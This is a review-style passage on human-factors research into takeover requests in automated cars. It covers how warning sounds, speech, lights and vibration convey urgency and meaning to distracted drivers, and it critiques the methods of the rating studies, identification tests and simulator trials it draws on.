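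NHTSA's research on collision warnings identified a different set of five characteristics that mainly determine perceived urgency: pitch, overtones, the length of each pulse, the share of the pulse spent at full loudness, and the gap between bursts. Gonzalez and colleagues found pitch less reliable, but the two results are compatible because pitch can have a real effect that varies with the conditions.

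Some evidence suggests that the ratings reflect more than a habit of calling fast things urgent. Russo and Jones compared urgency ratings with response times across their 13 pulse rates and found a correlation of −0.84, so people mostly responded faster to sounds rated more urgent. Suied, Susini and McAdams (2008), in *Evaluating Warning Sound Urgency With Reaction Times*, also found that people doing tracking tasks modelled on driving reacted faster when the pulses came closer together. Irregularly spaced pulses could capture attention too. Testing whether urgent sounds improve a takeover requires a simulator.

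### Comparing sound, light and vibration

Researchers can ask people to rate the urgency of a sound and a flash, even though they can't compare the two directly in physical units. In *Multimodal urgency coding*, Baldwin, Eisert and colleagues (2012) collected such ratings for sound, light and vibration, and used Stevens's law to put the results on comparable scales.

Van Erp, Toet and Janssen (2015), in *Uni-, bi- and tri-modal warning signals*, focused on how a signal's timing affects how urgent it seems. They had 78 people rate signals presented to one, two or three senses. The signals used 25 combinations of pulse length and interval between pulses, both ranging from 100 to 1,600 milliseconds. Signals with a higher pulse rate seemed more urgent. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that, with 100-millisecond pulses, the average rating rose from 2.3 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale as the interval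 fell from 1,600 to 100 milliseconds. For any given interval, a signal seemed most urgent when its pulses were as long as the interval.

Politis made the fullest comparison of the senses in the first experiment of his thesis. He designed warnings at three levels of urgency and presented each level as sound, light or vibration alone, in the three possible pairs, and all together, which made 21 signals. The more urgent signals had shorter gaps between pulses. He also varied the pitch of the sounds and the colour of the lights with the level of urgency, but kept the intensity the same. Twenty students rated each signal for urgency and annoyance on a slider from 0 to 100, once in front of a blank screen and once while watching a simulated drive in which they didn't steer.

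The students were not told the intended urgency levels, but their ratings clearly matched these levels. They also rated signals to three senses as most urgent, followed by signals to two and then one. The simulated drive made no overall difference to the ratings.

Students rated the light as more urgent than the sound alone, and about as urgent as the sound and vibration together. Based on earlier work, Politis had expected a visual signal to influence the ratings less than sound or vibration. However, the light was a coloured circle 12 centimetres across, flashing on the screen in front of the students, and Politis notes that the task demanded little visual attention. A driver reading a phone might not see it.

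The evidence for an effect of the number of senses is also weaker than it looks. Several students said they rated the warnings by how many signals came at once, an easy rule to adopt after experiencing all 21. The effect was small, and the analysis treated 1,080 data points from 20 people as independent, which overstates the certainty. But Politis notes that later studies, including one by van Erp and colleagues, found similar results, so the effect is probably real.

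Adding the urgency of a sound to that of a visual cue is still a crude way to predict how urgent they will seem together, because each could change how urgent the other seems. A fast beep, for example, could make a slow flash seem more urgent. Naka and Yamauchi (2023) point out in *Audio-Visual Cross-Modal Correspondences of Perceived Urgency* that researchers have rarely examined how urgency in one sense affects urgency in another.

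### A survey of 1,692 people

Bazilinskyy and colleagues paid people 20 US cents each to complete a 67-question survey on CrowdFlower, a website for small online tasks. They collected 3,000 responses from 102 countries in 15 hours, whereas laboratory studies of this kind usually rely on a few dozen students. They discarded 1,308 responses (44 percent) from people who could not identify the sound they had just played, skipped a question, said they had not heard a recording clearly or did not give the age at which they got a driving licence. This left 1,692 people in 91 countries, of whom 72 percent were men. The loss is large, but putting back the people with missing answers changed the average ratings by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale.

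Respondents read a short description of automated driving and takeover requests, then played recordings of voices, beeps, a bell, a horn and looming sounds, and looked at drawings of visual and vibrating warnings.

The beeps came in pairs, with a gap between pairs of 2 seconds, 1 second, 750 milliseconds or 430 milliseconds. Respondents rated their agreement that each version was urgent from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). The average rose from 2.28 for the slowest beeps to 4.20 for the fastest. On logarithmic axes, the four averages fell almost exactly on a straight line, with a correlation of 0.999 and an exponent of 0.66. The researchers took this to confirm Stevens's law.

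The straight-line fit is weak confirmation of a ratio law, because four averages that rise steadily will often lie close to a straight line, whatever the true relationship. The scale is a bigger problem. A ratio law requires numbers whose ratios are meaningful, but a person who rates one sound 4 and another 2 has not said that the first is twice as urgent. Scoring "disagree strongly" as 1 is also arbitrary. If the researchers had numbered the five answers from 0 to 4, the same responses would have given lowest and highest averages of 1.28 and 3.20, and the exponent based on them would have been about 0.98 instead of 0.65.

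The scale also stops at 5, an average that beeps about 30 percent faster than the fastest ones would reach if the fitted law held. The seven-point scale in the study by van Erp and colleagues has the same limits, though they don't affect the finding that urgency rose with rate. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents did no true magnitude estimation and advise caution in generalizing. The survey does establish the order. In every country with at least 25 respondents, people found the fastest beeps more urgent than the slowest, on whatever headphones or speakers they had.

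Among the looming sounds, the one-second sound got the lowest average urgency rating, 2.52, and the five-second sound the highest, 3.17. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that a sound that swells quickly should suggest a danger approaching quickly. They suggest that listeners may have found the rise in volume hard to hear in so short a sound, and that the sound lacked context because nothing on the road matched it. Length may also explain the result, since Hellier and Edworthy had found that longer bursts seemed more urgent. A five-second looming sound is hard to use in a takeover request with a seven-second time budget because it takes up most of that time.

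### What people say they would prefer

The survey also described five takeover situations and offered every combination of sound, visual message and vibration. The researchers ranked the situations from least to most urgent:

| Situation | Most popular request | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway exit | Sound alone | 28% |
| Lane change | Sound alone | 23% |
| Roadworks | Sound and vibration | 26% |
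| Automation failure | Sound, visual message and vibration | 41% |
| Accident ahead | Sound, visual message and vibration | 46% |

People wanted more signals as the situation became more urgent, which fits Politis's finding that warnings with more signals seem more urgent. But no option won a majority in any situation, and just over a quarter of respondents chose sound alone for the motorway exit. The results support using more than sound to warn of an accident, but they don't show that drivers agree on the best signal for a lane change.

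People may have wanted three signals in an emergency because they thought three would feel more serious, or because they thought at least one would get through if the others failed. The survey did not separate these motives. Respondents also had to imagine being distracted, although they were paying attention to the survey as they answered.

The use of still drawings may have counted against signals designed for the edge of vision. Among the visual requests, respondents preferred an icon projected onto the windscreen, with an average agreement of 3.76, and an icon on the dashboard, with 3.69. A strip of lights along the bottom of the windscreen came last, with 2.84. An icon's meaning is more obvious in a still drawing than that of a strip of lights. The strip's main advantage is that a driver might notice it while looking elsewhere, which is hard to judge when looking straight at a picture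 of it.

Survey respondents preferred vibration in the steering wheel to vibration in the seat or seat belt, even though a driver using a phone may not be holding the wheel. The survey had not mentioned that drivers could take their hands off the wheel.

People preferred speech to the other sounds. A female voice saying "Please take over!" got an average rating of 3.60 and a male voice 3.34, while the horn got only 2.27. When respondents picked the most urgent of the five types of sound, 31 percent chose the male voice, 29 percent the female voice and 26 percent the horn. Whether the voice is male or female seems to make little difference to urgency, though the survey included only one of each. The voices differed mainly in how much people liked them. About half the respondents, and more of the men than of the women, thought people often prefer a female voice in cars because it is more pleasant.

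### Spoken requests

A spoken warning can convey urgency through both its words and its sound. To separate the two, Bazilinskyy and de Winter made 140 recordings with a speech synthesiser for *Analyzing crowdsourced ratings of speech-based take-over requests for automated driving* (2017). Some used the same phrase, "Take over, please", in six voices at nine speeds, with and without the noise of a moving car. Others varied the words. After exclusions, the study had ratings from 2,669 people in 95 countries. Each person heard ten recordings chosen at random and rated how far they agreed that each was urgent, commanding, pleasant and easy to understand.

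Faster speech seemed more urgent in all six voices, as faster beeps do. The fastest versions lasted about three-quarters as long as normal speech, and the slowest about one and a half times as long. Faster speech also gives the driver the whole message sooner. But speech became less pleasant at high speeds, and the most pleasant speed differed between voices.

Listeners rated one voice the most urgent, that of a man who seemed to be shouting from far away. It was by far the quietest recording, so loudness can't explain its urgency, though listeners could turn up the volume. It was also the least pleasant voice and the hardest to understand. This is a problem for takeover requests, because an urgent shout wouldn't help a driver who couldn't make out the words. However, the quality that made the voice urgent may be separate from the quietness that made it hard to understand.

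Wording also clearly affected how urgent a warning seemed. "Take over immediately" and "Danger: take over" seemed the most urgent, and "Could you please take over?" the least. Ratings differed slightly between the male and female voices, but not in a simple pattern. Three phrases with "please" seemed more urgent in the female voice, while "Take over now" seemed more urgent in the male one.

In background noise, people found the female voice easier to understand than the male one, especially when the noise was louder. Research in military cockpits had found the opposite. Each study used particular voices in a particular kind of noise, so neither is a good basis for a general rule about male and female voices. The listener's background mattered more than whether the voice was male or female. People in India rated a voice with an Indian English accent 4.20 out of 5 for ease of understanding,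 while people in the United States rated it 3.23. One advantage of beeps over speech in cars sold around the world is that beeps have no accent.

### The price in annoyance

Drivers may switch off a system whose warnings annoy them, so designers want warnings that sound urgent without being too annoying. Urgency and annoyance usually rise together. Across the 14 phrases that Bazilinskyy and de Winter tested, those rated more urgent were also rated more commanding (correlation of 0.92) and less pleasant (−0.72). The horn had an especially poor balance of urgency and annoyance in the survey by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, where 53 percent of respondents named it the most annoying sound, twice as many as named it the most urgent.

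Changing a warning's timing, pitch and colour together seems to add more urgency than annoyance. In Politis's experiment, annoyance ratings rose with the intended level of urgency, but much less sharply than urgency ratings did. The step from medium to high had a very large effect on urgency ratings (*r* = 0.91, where the maximum is 1) but only a moderate effect on annoyance ratings (*r* = 0.47).

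Using more senses also made Politis's warnings more annoying, though again this effect was weaker than the effect on urgency. The flashing light alone was the least annoying, and the combination of all three signals was the most. Students found a light and a sound together less annoying than any pair that included vibration. The vibration came from a belt around the waist, which some of them said they disliked. Politis moved it to the wrist in later experiments, so the result may be due more to the belt than to vibration in general.

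How much annoyance is acceptable depends on the situation. Marshall, Lee and Austria asked people in 2007 how urgent, annoying and appropriate various in-car alerts were. People judged an alert's appropriateness mainly by its urgency in urgent situations and mainly by its annoyance in minor ones. Few drivers would resent a harsh sound that warned them of a crash, but many would resent one that announced a motorway exit ten minutes ahead, especially if they heard it every day. None of these rating studies followed people long enough to measure that resentment.

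### Urgent, but without a meaning

People judge how urgent a sound seems by comparing it with other sounds. Politis's students experienced all 21 signals before they rated any of them, and the survey respondents could play the slow and fast beeps one after the other. A driver on the motorway hears only one version, perhaps for the first time in weeks, and has nothing to compare it with. Drivers may be unable to tell two levels apart when they hear them on different days, even if they could easily rank them side by side. In his next experiment, Politis asked people to name the level of each signal.

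A high rating also doesn't show that the listener knows what the sound refers to. The fastest beeps in the survey scored 4.20 for urgency, though they didn't stand for anything. The driver with the phone could give them the same score while believing that a tyre had burst or a door was open.

Asking people whether a message is easy to understand doesn't show whether they understood it correctly, because they may be confident and wrong. Colleagues told Bazilinskyy and de Winter that "take over" is easy to confuse with "overtake" (to pass the vehicle in front). A driver who made that mistake could truthfully report that the message was urgent and clear, then pull out to pass the stopped vehicle without checking the middle lane.

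## Identification tests: whether listeners know what a sound means

Identification tests have correct answers, unlike ratings. Depending on the test, listeners name either the urgency level the designer gave a sound, such as high or low, or what the sound refers to, such as a stopped vehicle or low oil.

People are much better at naming levels, but a driver who gets the level right may still not know what has happened.

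### Naming the level

Nineteen of the 20 students who had rated Politis's warnings for urgency also took part in his second experiment, which used the same 21 signals. Each signal lasted 1.5 seconds and used sound, light or vibration, alone or in combination. The low-urgency sound was two half-second pulses at 400 hertz, the medium one was five shorter pulses at 700 hertz, and the high one was eight very short pulses at 1,000 hertz. The corresponding lights were yellow, orange and red.

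Training took about 80 seconds. A label on the screen introduced each level with an example, and the seven signals of that level followed. The examples were an impending collision (high), low fuel (medium) and an incoming message (low). The students then received every signal three times in random order, 8 to 20 seconds apart, and pressed one of three buttons on a steering wheel as quickly as they could. They did this once in front of a blank screen and once while steering a simulated car at about 60 mph.

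They named the right level 94.7 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 33 percent. Politis later ran a similar test, his sixth experiment, with 20 new participants and about six minutes of training. The table gives the share of correct answers in both:

| Signal | Second experiment | Sixth experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 97% | 93% |
| Light or text | 95% | 93% |
| Vibration | 86% | 65% |
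| Sound and vibration | 96% | 92% |
| Sound and light or text | 96% | 96% |
| Vibration and light or text | 94% | 95% |
| All three | 94% | 94% |

In the second experiment, the students were as accurate with sound alone as with light alone or with both. This suggests that a sound can convey urgency without a visual cue. Accuracy matters most for high-urgency signals, and it was highest for them, at 98 percent compared with 90 percent for low-urgency ones.

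The students recognised the urgency level sooner from the light, or from the light and sound together, than from the sound alone. One reason may be that they could see the colour at once but had to hear at least two pulses to judge the rate, and the second pulse of the low-urgency sound began one second after the first. That can't be the whole explanation, because they could hear the pitch immediately. As in the rating experiment, the light also had the advantage of flashing on the screen they were facing.

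The high scores are limited evidence that the students understood the sounds as levels of urgency. There were only three levels, and the sounds differed in pitch, pulse length and rate all at once. A student could have learned them as the low, middle and high notes and scored just as well with buttons labelled A, B and C. Only the students' earlier ratings show that the sounds also seemed urgent in the intended order.

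The students also knew the signals better than the 80 seconds of training suggests, since they had already rated each one six times. They expected a signal every few seconds and only had to press a button, and nothing happened afterward. A driver, by contrast, might hear a takeover request after 40 minutes of reading and have to act on it. Even the easy steering task cut accuracy from 96 to 92 percent.

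### Beeps against words

The sixth experiment was harder. It used new participants, who steered throughout at just over 70 mph and had to deal with 42 signals instead of 21. Half the signals were abstract, much as before, except that the more urgent sounds and vibrations were now also stronger. The other half used language, through a voice, written text and a vibration that copied the voice's rhythm and pitch. Each level of urgency had one message: "Danger! Collision imminent", "Warning! Left side headlamp out" and "Notice! Call and win free tickets".

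Participants named the wrong level for 11 percent of the abstract signals and 10 percent of the language-based ones, which is not a significant difference. Almost half of all errors came from vibration alone. On average, people recognised the abstract signals slightly faster, in 1.41 seconds compared with 1.57. With sound alone, however, they recognised the level sooner from the voice than from the beeps, possibly because the voice's first word identified the level.

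It would be easy to conclude from this that beeps convey about as much as speech. But the test asked only for the urgency level. A driver who hears "Left side headlamp out" knows which lamp has failed, while one who hears five medium pulses knows only that something is moderately urgent. The three buttons gave participants no way to show this extra knowledge, so the test could not measure the main advantage of speech. (Whether speech improves an actual takeover is a question for simulator trials.)

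One participant told Politis afterwards that they had pressed the buttons to show how urgent they thought each signal was, not the level they had learned. Politis discarded that person's response times. The misunderstanding is reasonable, since people may disagree with a designer about how urgent a broken headlamp is. A driver who disagrees may know what a warning means and still score badly.

### Alarms and lesser messages

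Politis told his participants what the levels were, but a driver in an unfamiliar car may not have been told what its sounds mean. In *Driver-Vehicle Interfaces for Advanced Crash Warning Systems*, Lerner, Singer and colleagues (2015) report a series of experiments for NHTSA on how people interpret unexplained in-car sounds.

Twenty-one people first listened to 29 equally loud sounds, closely based on those in real cars. They sorted the sounds on a screen into four categories: warnings of an imminent collision, less critical alerts about events such as a lane departure, notifications about the car's status, and social notifications such as one for an email.

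People generally separated warnings and alerts from the other two categories, but they hardly agreed on which sounds were warnings and which were alerts. Sometimes two people gave the same reason for opposite choices. The researchers therefore merged warnings and alerts into a single category, alarms, after collecting the data.

They then looked for the acoustic properties that best predicted whether people would call a sound an alarm. Four properties together explained 58 percent of the variation. To check them, the researchers gave other participants a plain tone and let them adjust it until it became, or stopped being, a highly urgent collision warning. Another group adjusted the tone until it matched their ideal warning:

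| Property | Cutoff for an alarm, from sorting | Average point where a tone became a warning | Average ideal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each pulse spent at full loudness | At least 70% | Not adjusted | Not adjusted |
| Gap between bursts | At most 125 ms | 330 ms | 254 ms |
| Harmonics (overtones, which make a tone harsher) | At least 3 | Not adjusted | Not adjusted |
| Basic pitch | At least 1,000 Hz | 932 Hz | 1,576 Hz |

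The two methods gave similar results for pitch but not for the gap between pulses. Lerner and colleagues attribute the difference to the way each pulse in the adjustable tone faded in and out, which could have made the tone sound faster than the gap alone would. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The first sorting experiment was a weak basis for the four exact cutoffs. The researchers chose them partly by judgment, and only one of the 29 sounds met them all. In a second experiment, 15 new people sorted 52 sounds, and the same criteria did better, explaining 61 percent of the variation.

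Finally, 22 students sorted 26 sounds and then classified them again in a driving simulator while watching a screen for repeated numbers. They braked for an alarm and pressed one of two buttons for a status or social notification. They classified sounds as alarms more than 90 percent of the time when the sounds met all four criteria, below 65 percent when they met three, below 20 percent when they met one and below 10 percent when they met none. They responded within 1.5 seconds on average when a sound met all four criteria, but took more than 2 seconds when it met only the loudness criterion. They also classified sounds that met none of the criteria quickly, and were slower with those that met only some.

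The students were less distracted than this suggests, because the number task paused just before each sound. They had a free moment and could tell that a sound was coming. They had also sorted the same sounds earlier in the session. So the experiment shows that steering a car doesn't change how people classify these sounds, but it doesn't show that a driver absorbed in something else would classify them just as well.

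Designers can make a takeover request that most people take for an alarm without training. A driver holding a phone is then less likely to mistake it for a message, at least in a quiet car, since cabin noise can weaken the impression. However, listeners did not reliably separate warnings from alerts. A designer might want a harsh sound for a blocked lane and a milder one for a motorway exit some minutes away, but drivers who have not learned the difference may put both in the same category.

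People seem able to tell a threat from a reason for caution when they see the road, but they don't agree on which beep stands for which. Lerner, Robinson and colleagues (2014), in *Human Factors for Connected Vehicles*, showed people 78 simulated driving scenarios and asked how important it was to receive information about each one right away. The ratings tended to fall into three groups, which the researchers called high threat, caution and no urgency.

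### How many meanings people can learn

Another of Politis's experiments, which used vibrations instead of sounds, shows that people can recognise how urgent a warning is without knowing what it refers to. The vibrations copied six spoken warnings, two at each level of urgency. Participants could feel each vibration as often as they liked before choosing which of the six written messages it stood for. For the two most urgent messages, they chose a message of the right level 80 percent of the time but the right message only 50 percent of the time. Recognising the level equally often and then guessing between its two messages would have made them right 40 percent of the time, so they knew little more than the level.

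People can learn what abstract sounds mean, but only for a small number of sounds. Patterson, a hearing researcher, wrote guidelines for warnings in civil aircraft in 1982. According to Isherwood and McKeown (2016), in *Semantic congruency of auditory warnings*, he concluded that people could learn four to six signals fairly quickly but needed much more effort to learn any more. *Designing informative warning signals* reports that when about seven abstract warnings are in use, people fail to recognise them 40 percent of the time and need training and retraining to do better.

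Cars may already be near the limit on how many warning sounds drivers can identify. In their sorting experiments, Lerner and colleagues used sounds that imitated warnings for collisions, lane departures, reversing, tiredness, open doors, low fuel, seat belts and parking. Few drivers need to know all eight by ear, because some have other clues to their meaning. A seat-belt chime, for example, comes on as the car sets off, and an icon usually explains it. But a takeover warning would add another sound, and if it had different versions for different causes, each version would count towards the limit.

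### Sounds with a meaning of their own

An auditory icon should be easier to learn because the listener already knows what makes the sound. Isherwood and McKeown tested this with 24 people. Half learned auditory icons for eight driving situations, and the other half learned abstract sounds. The situations included an open door, low tyre pressure, a car in the blind spot and a rapidly shrinking gap to the vehicle ahead.

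Each group had four good matches and four bad ones. An icon was a good match if a driver might expect to hear it in that situation. An abstract sound, which can't resemble anything, was a good match if it seemed as urgent as the situation. Half of each group had one set of good matches, and the other half had the reverse.

The researchers told participants all the pairings and gave them 16 practice trials with feedback. In each trial, a sound played and the participant clicked one of eight pictures, so a guess would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Participants came back the next day and again a week later, and each later session began with a recall test and a short refresher. By the end of the fourth session, they had heard each sound 24 times in the task.

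People who learned icons were more accurate throughout, and the type of sound accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy between people. Practice helped everyone, but those who learned abstract sounds were still less accurate after all four sessions. People identified even the badly matched icons more accurately than the abstract sounds. Isherwood and McKeown suggest that a familiar sound is easier to remember because people can name it, and "the horn" is easier to remember than a particular run of pulses.

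People responded more slowly to the badly matched icons than to any other sounds, even after practice, presumably because they first had to suppress the sound's obvious meaning. A designer who can't find a good icon may therefore do better with a beep if speed matters most.

The result for the abstract sounds is more relevant to most takeover requests. People were no faster at picking the right situation when the sound's urgency matched the situation's. Matching urgency may well help a driver judge how soon to act, but in this experiment it did little to help people remember what a sound meant.

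Research on hospital alarms, many of which are tonal, has found similar results. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* reports that volunteers responded faster and more accurately to auditory icons than to tonal alarms while doing a memory task. It made no difference whether they had learned the sounds as named hazards or as the first, second and third in a sequence.

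### When a clear meaning is the wrong one

Recognising what a warning sound refers to helps drivers only if that hazard is present. In *Use of Auditory Icons as Emergency Warnings*, Graham (1999) had people sit in an experimental vehicle facing a projected road and brake when there was a risk of collision. The warning was a car horn, skidding tyres, a simple tone or a voice saying "ahead". People braked significantly faster for the horn and the tyres than for the tone or the voice, but they also braked more often when there was no collision to avoid.

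Graham explains both results by how urgent the sounds seemed and by the meaning they already had. The sound of a skid suggests a crash so directly that people may brake before checking the road, whereas an ambiguous beep at least gives them a reason to look. Braking immediately would help the driver with the phone if a stationary vehicle blocked the lane. But if the car had merely reached the end of the road section where the system works, the skid sound could make the driver brake hard in front of following traffic.

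Drivers could also mistake a car horn played through the loudspeakers for another car's horn, or another car's horn for a warning, as Isherwood and McKeown point out. They mention a proposal to play the auditory icon together with a conventional alarm tone, so that drivers know the sound comes from their own car.

Some takeover requests also have no obvious auditory icon. Drivers wouldn't recognise a failing sensor, a stationary vehicle or the end of a stretch of road where automated driving is permitted by its sound. The sound of skidding tyres suggests what happens if nobody avoids a stopped vehicle more than it suggests the vehicle itself. So the good results for icons probably apply to only some reasons for a takeover, mostly those that involve a crash.

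### Speech and hybrids

Speech can name whatever a warning refers to. Nees and Liebman (2023), in *Auditory Icons, Earcons, Spearcons, and Speech*, combined studies of short alerts from many kinds of machine. Speech, spearcons (spoken phrases sped up until they barely sound like words), and hybrids of speech and another sound all performed better than auditory icons and, by a larger margin, earcons. All the types of alert demanded about the same effort and interfered about equally with another task. However, the results varied so much between studies that a wide range of effects remains possible. The ranking is a reasonable starting point for choosing a takeover request, but it may not hold in a car with a distracted driver.

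*Effects of speech and non-speech sounds on short-term memory* (2005) tested non-critical messages for drivers and found that longer spoken messages could disrupt what people were holding in memory, a drawback that the averages may hide. Single keywords, icons and earcons did not have this effect, but people took comparatively long to respond to earcons. A keyword may therefore be a good compromise, provided it is less ambiguous than "left".

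Researchers have compared types of warning sound most thoroughly for a different hazard, the railway crossing. Landry and Croschere, in *Subjective Assessment of In-Vehicle Auditory Warnings for Rail Grade Crossings*, had 31 people assess 16 spoken warnings, seven train-related icons and nine earcons. Nadri and Lee, in *Effects of auditory display types and acoustic variables on subjective driver assessment*, then had 24 people rate 36 alerts (earcons, speech and hybrids of the two) on 11 scales. The hybrids got better ratings than either speech or earcons for acceptance, safety and how well people felt they understood them.

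These ratings don't test whether participants understood the alerts. Because the study was about railway crossings, participants could work out what an alert was about before hearing it, and they never had to tell a crossing alert from one for a stopped car or a failed sensor. The preference for hybrid alerts may still be justified, because the tone can get the driver's attention while the words give the reason. A driver who misses the first word because of the phone has at least heard the tone.

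By contrast, older US design principles, which Lerner and colleagues cite in their report on crash warnings, advise against putting a tone before a spoken warning unless the designer can show that it helps. Part of the concern must be how long the warning takes. The railway researchers chose a hybrid alert after two rounds of ratings and tested it on 35 people in a simulator, where it improved their driving at crossings. The title of their paper, *Slow down. Rail crossing ahead. Look left and right at the crossing* (2023), gives an idea of how long such a message is. At 150 words a minute, those 12 words last 4.8 seconds. A driver with a seven-second time budget who waited for the message to end would have 2.2 seconds left.

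The U.S. Department of Transportation's guidelines give conflicting advice for takeover requests. They recommend speech when drivers might forget the meaning of a tone under stress, but advise against it for time-critical tasks. A takeover in front of a blocked lane is both stressful and time-critical. The guidelines rate simple tones as good for drawing attention to a display but only fair for warnings that have to inform, such as one about a rear-end collision. They rate auditory icons as good for informing but poor for drawing attention to a display.

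### Drivers who seldom hear the sound

People learn to identify abstract sounds mainly through practice, and takeover requests may offer little of it. Isherwood and McKeown's participants heard each sound 24 times in little more than a week, and they describe this amount of learning as a luxury that real alarms may not allow. Their participants remembered the pairings better at each recall test, including the one a week later, so a week's gap need not erase what people have learned. But they had received feedback at every session. A driver who hears one warning in spring and the next in autumn gets no practice in between, and may never have found out what caused the first takeover if it went smoothly.

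Drivers also change cars. *Auditory Icons*, a paper on warnings in truck cabs, points out that drivers who switch to different equipment often have to learn a new set of sounds while overcoming their old associations. A beep that meant "door open" in the old truck could mean something much more serious in the new one.

Lerner and colleagues tested a mild version of this in the same 2015 project as their sorting experiments. Over three days, people in a driving simulator repeatedly had a vehicle brake sharply ahead of them, and most heard a collision warning each time. On the third day, the researchers told them they were driving a different car and changed the warning for some of them. Among the 71 people with usable data, the change had no reliable overall effect on response times. Two groups that heard a clearly different sound crashed more often on the next drive than a group whose warning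 stayed the same, but the groups were small and the overall comparison of crashes was not significant.

The researchers suggest that recognising a sound as an urgent warning may matter more for drivers than recognising the particular sound. This seems right for a collision warning, since the driver nearly always needs to look ahead and brake. It seems less applicable to a takeover request, which can require several different responses.

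Even the participants who did badly in these tests had help that a driver lacks. Politis gave them three buttons, and Isherwood and McKeown gave them eight pictures, one of which was always right. The driver with the phone has no list of possible answers and may not think of a failed sensor. A fairer test of a new takeover sound would be to play it once, without explanation, to people busy with something else, then ask what they think has happened and what they would do.

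## Simulator trials: sound alone against sound with a second signal

In a driving simulator, people are usually busy when the warning comes and have to act on it. Experimenters mostly measure how quickly and smoothly they respond, and seldom ask them what they think has happened.

To test whether the beeps in the blocked-lane example would work better with a flashing light, an experimenter can compare the beeps alone with the beeps and light together, keeping the traffic, the instructions and the side task (whatever drivers do instead of driving) the same. Many experimenters instead compare the beeps and light together with the light alone. That comparison measures the effect of adding beeps, so it doesn't help a designer decide whether to add a light to a car that already beeps.

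### What sound adds to other signals

In *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving*, Naujoks, Mai and Neukum compared two kinds of takeover warning in a test with 16 people. A simulated car drove them through dense motorway traffic at 50 km/h while they read magazine articles. It handed back control where the lane markings ended on a straight road, where temporary lines led through roadworks, and in a curve for no obvious reason. All the drivers saw an icon flashing on a screen in the centre console, and some also heard a one-second tone.

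Drivers who heard the tone put their hands back on the wheel after 2.29 seconds on average, compared with 6.19 seconds for those who only saw the icon. The medians were almost the same, at 1.99 and 2.04 seconds. The averages differed because a few drivers took very long to respond to the icon. The slowest 5 percent of responses took about 21 seconds or more without the tone, and about 5.6 seconds or more with it. Drivers without the tone also strayed further from the middle of the lane. Their largest deviation averaged 0.84 metres, compared with 0.43 metres for drivers who heard the tone.

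With only 43 usable responses, the slowest 5 percent is just one or two in each group. Still, the tone seems to have greatly helped drivers who would have missed the icon, while making little difference to those who would have seen it anyway. This looks like substitution, in which one signal alerts drivers who missed the other.

Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter (2017), in *Driver response times to auditory, visual, and tactile take-over requests*, tested 101 drivers but never combined two signals. Each driver got two requests from beeps, two from flashing LEDs and two from a vibrating seat. One group watched a television comedy on a tablet, one read newspaper articles on it, and one played a guessing game over a hands-free phone. The drivers always had more than ten seconds before they reached the problem. The table shows how long they took on average:

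| Driver's action | Lights | Beeps | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 1.94 s | 1.57 s | 1.44 s |
| First slight movement of the wheel | 2.29 s | 1.54 s | 1.47 s |
| First deliberate turn of the wheel | 5.93 s | 5.29 s | 5.48 s |

Drivers were significantly slower to look up and to move the wheel after the lights than after the beeps or vibrations. The differences were no longer significant by the first deliberate turn.

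The researchers found no sign that the side task changed the advantage of beeps over lights, although multiple resource theory predicts that it should. However, they had moved the lights to where each group was likely to be looking, so the readers were less likely to miss them than they would be in most cars. The experimenter also paused the comedy at each request, which gave that group an extra cue. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the theory's prediction.

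The takeover requests in *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Cui, 2025) always combined at least two of three signals: a voice asking the driver to take over immediately, a red message on the dashboard screen, and a vibrating seat back. Thirty people watched a popular television series on a phone while a simulated car drove along a city road at 50 km/h. Four times, something blocked the way and they had seven seconds to respond.

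| Signals | Average time to first reaction | Failed takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, message and vibration | 0.99 s | 1 of 29 |
| Voice and message | 1.43 s | 2 of 28 |
| Voice and vibration | 1.54 s | 2 of 29 |
| Message and vibration | 2.82 s | 8 of 28 |

The combination without sound clearly did worst. The true number of failures may be higher, because the researchers discarded six takeovers as errors, including some in which the driver never took over. Adding the message to the voice and vibration significantly shortened the first reaction, by about half a second. But no condition used only the voice, so we can't tell whether either of the other signals improves on it.

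The experiment on emergency-vehicle alerts by Weibull and colleagues has the same gap, because drivers either heard or read a sentence, never both. They were also already driving, so they had nothing to take over. Weibull and colleagues suggest reserving combined signals for more urgent warnings, such as those about an imminent collision ahead.

### What a second signal adds to sound

Several researchers tested sound both alone and with other signals. Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017), in *Take-over again*, added a vibrating seat to beeps. Politis, in his ninth and tenth experiments, and Huang, Derakhshan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, added a visual signal. Salminen, Farooq and colleagues, in *Unimodal and Multimodal Signals to Support Control Transitions in Semiautonomous Vehicles*, added lights and vibration together.

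| Experiment | Added to the sound | Measure | Sound alone | With the addition | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Take-over again* | Vibration | First deliberate turn of the wheel | 2.91 s | 2.67 s | No |
| Politis, ninth | Text | Correct first response | 94% | 98% | No |
| Politis, tenth | Light or text | Driver braked | 99.3% | 100% | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Warning triangle and outlined hazard | Reaction time | Slower | Faster | Yes |
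| Salminen and colleagues | Lights and vibration | Pressing the takeover button | 2.26 s | 1.80 s | Not tested |

The 24 people in *Take-over again* faced almost the same situation as in the blocked-lane example, with a stationary car ahead and the same speed and time budget. Before each request, they searched a tablet screen for a circle slightly larger than the others. They drove one session with beeps, one with vibrations and one with both, and took over six times in each.

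Everyone avoided the car in all three sessions. On average, drivers responded slightly sooner on every measure with both signals than with beeps alone, but none of the differences was significant. The researchers had usable times for only 21 people, so they could easily have missed a real gain of about 0.2 seconds. They calculate that braking 0.2 seconds sooner would reduce a car's collision speed by about 6 km/h. However, braking time was the only measure on which the averages were practically equal, at 1.91 seconds with beeps alone and 1.87 with both signals.

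The drivers rated beeps and vibration together as significantly more useful than beeps alone. The number who would choose the combination in an emergency rose from 5 before the experiment to 12 afterwards. They may have valued the reassurance of a second signal, or preferred the combination because they were familiar with it from the practice drive.

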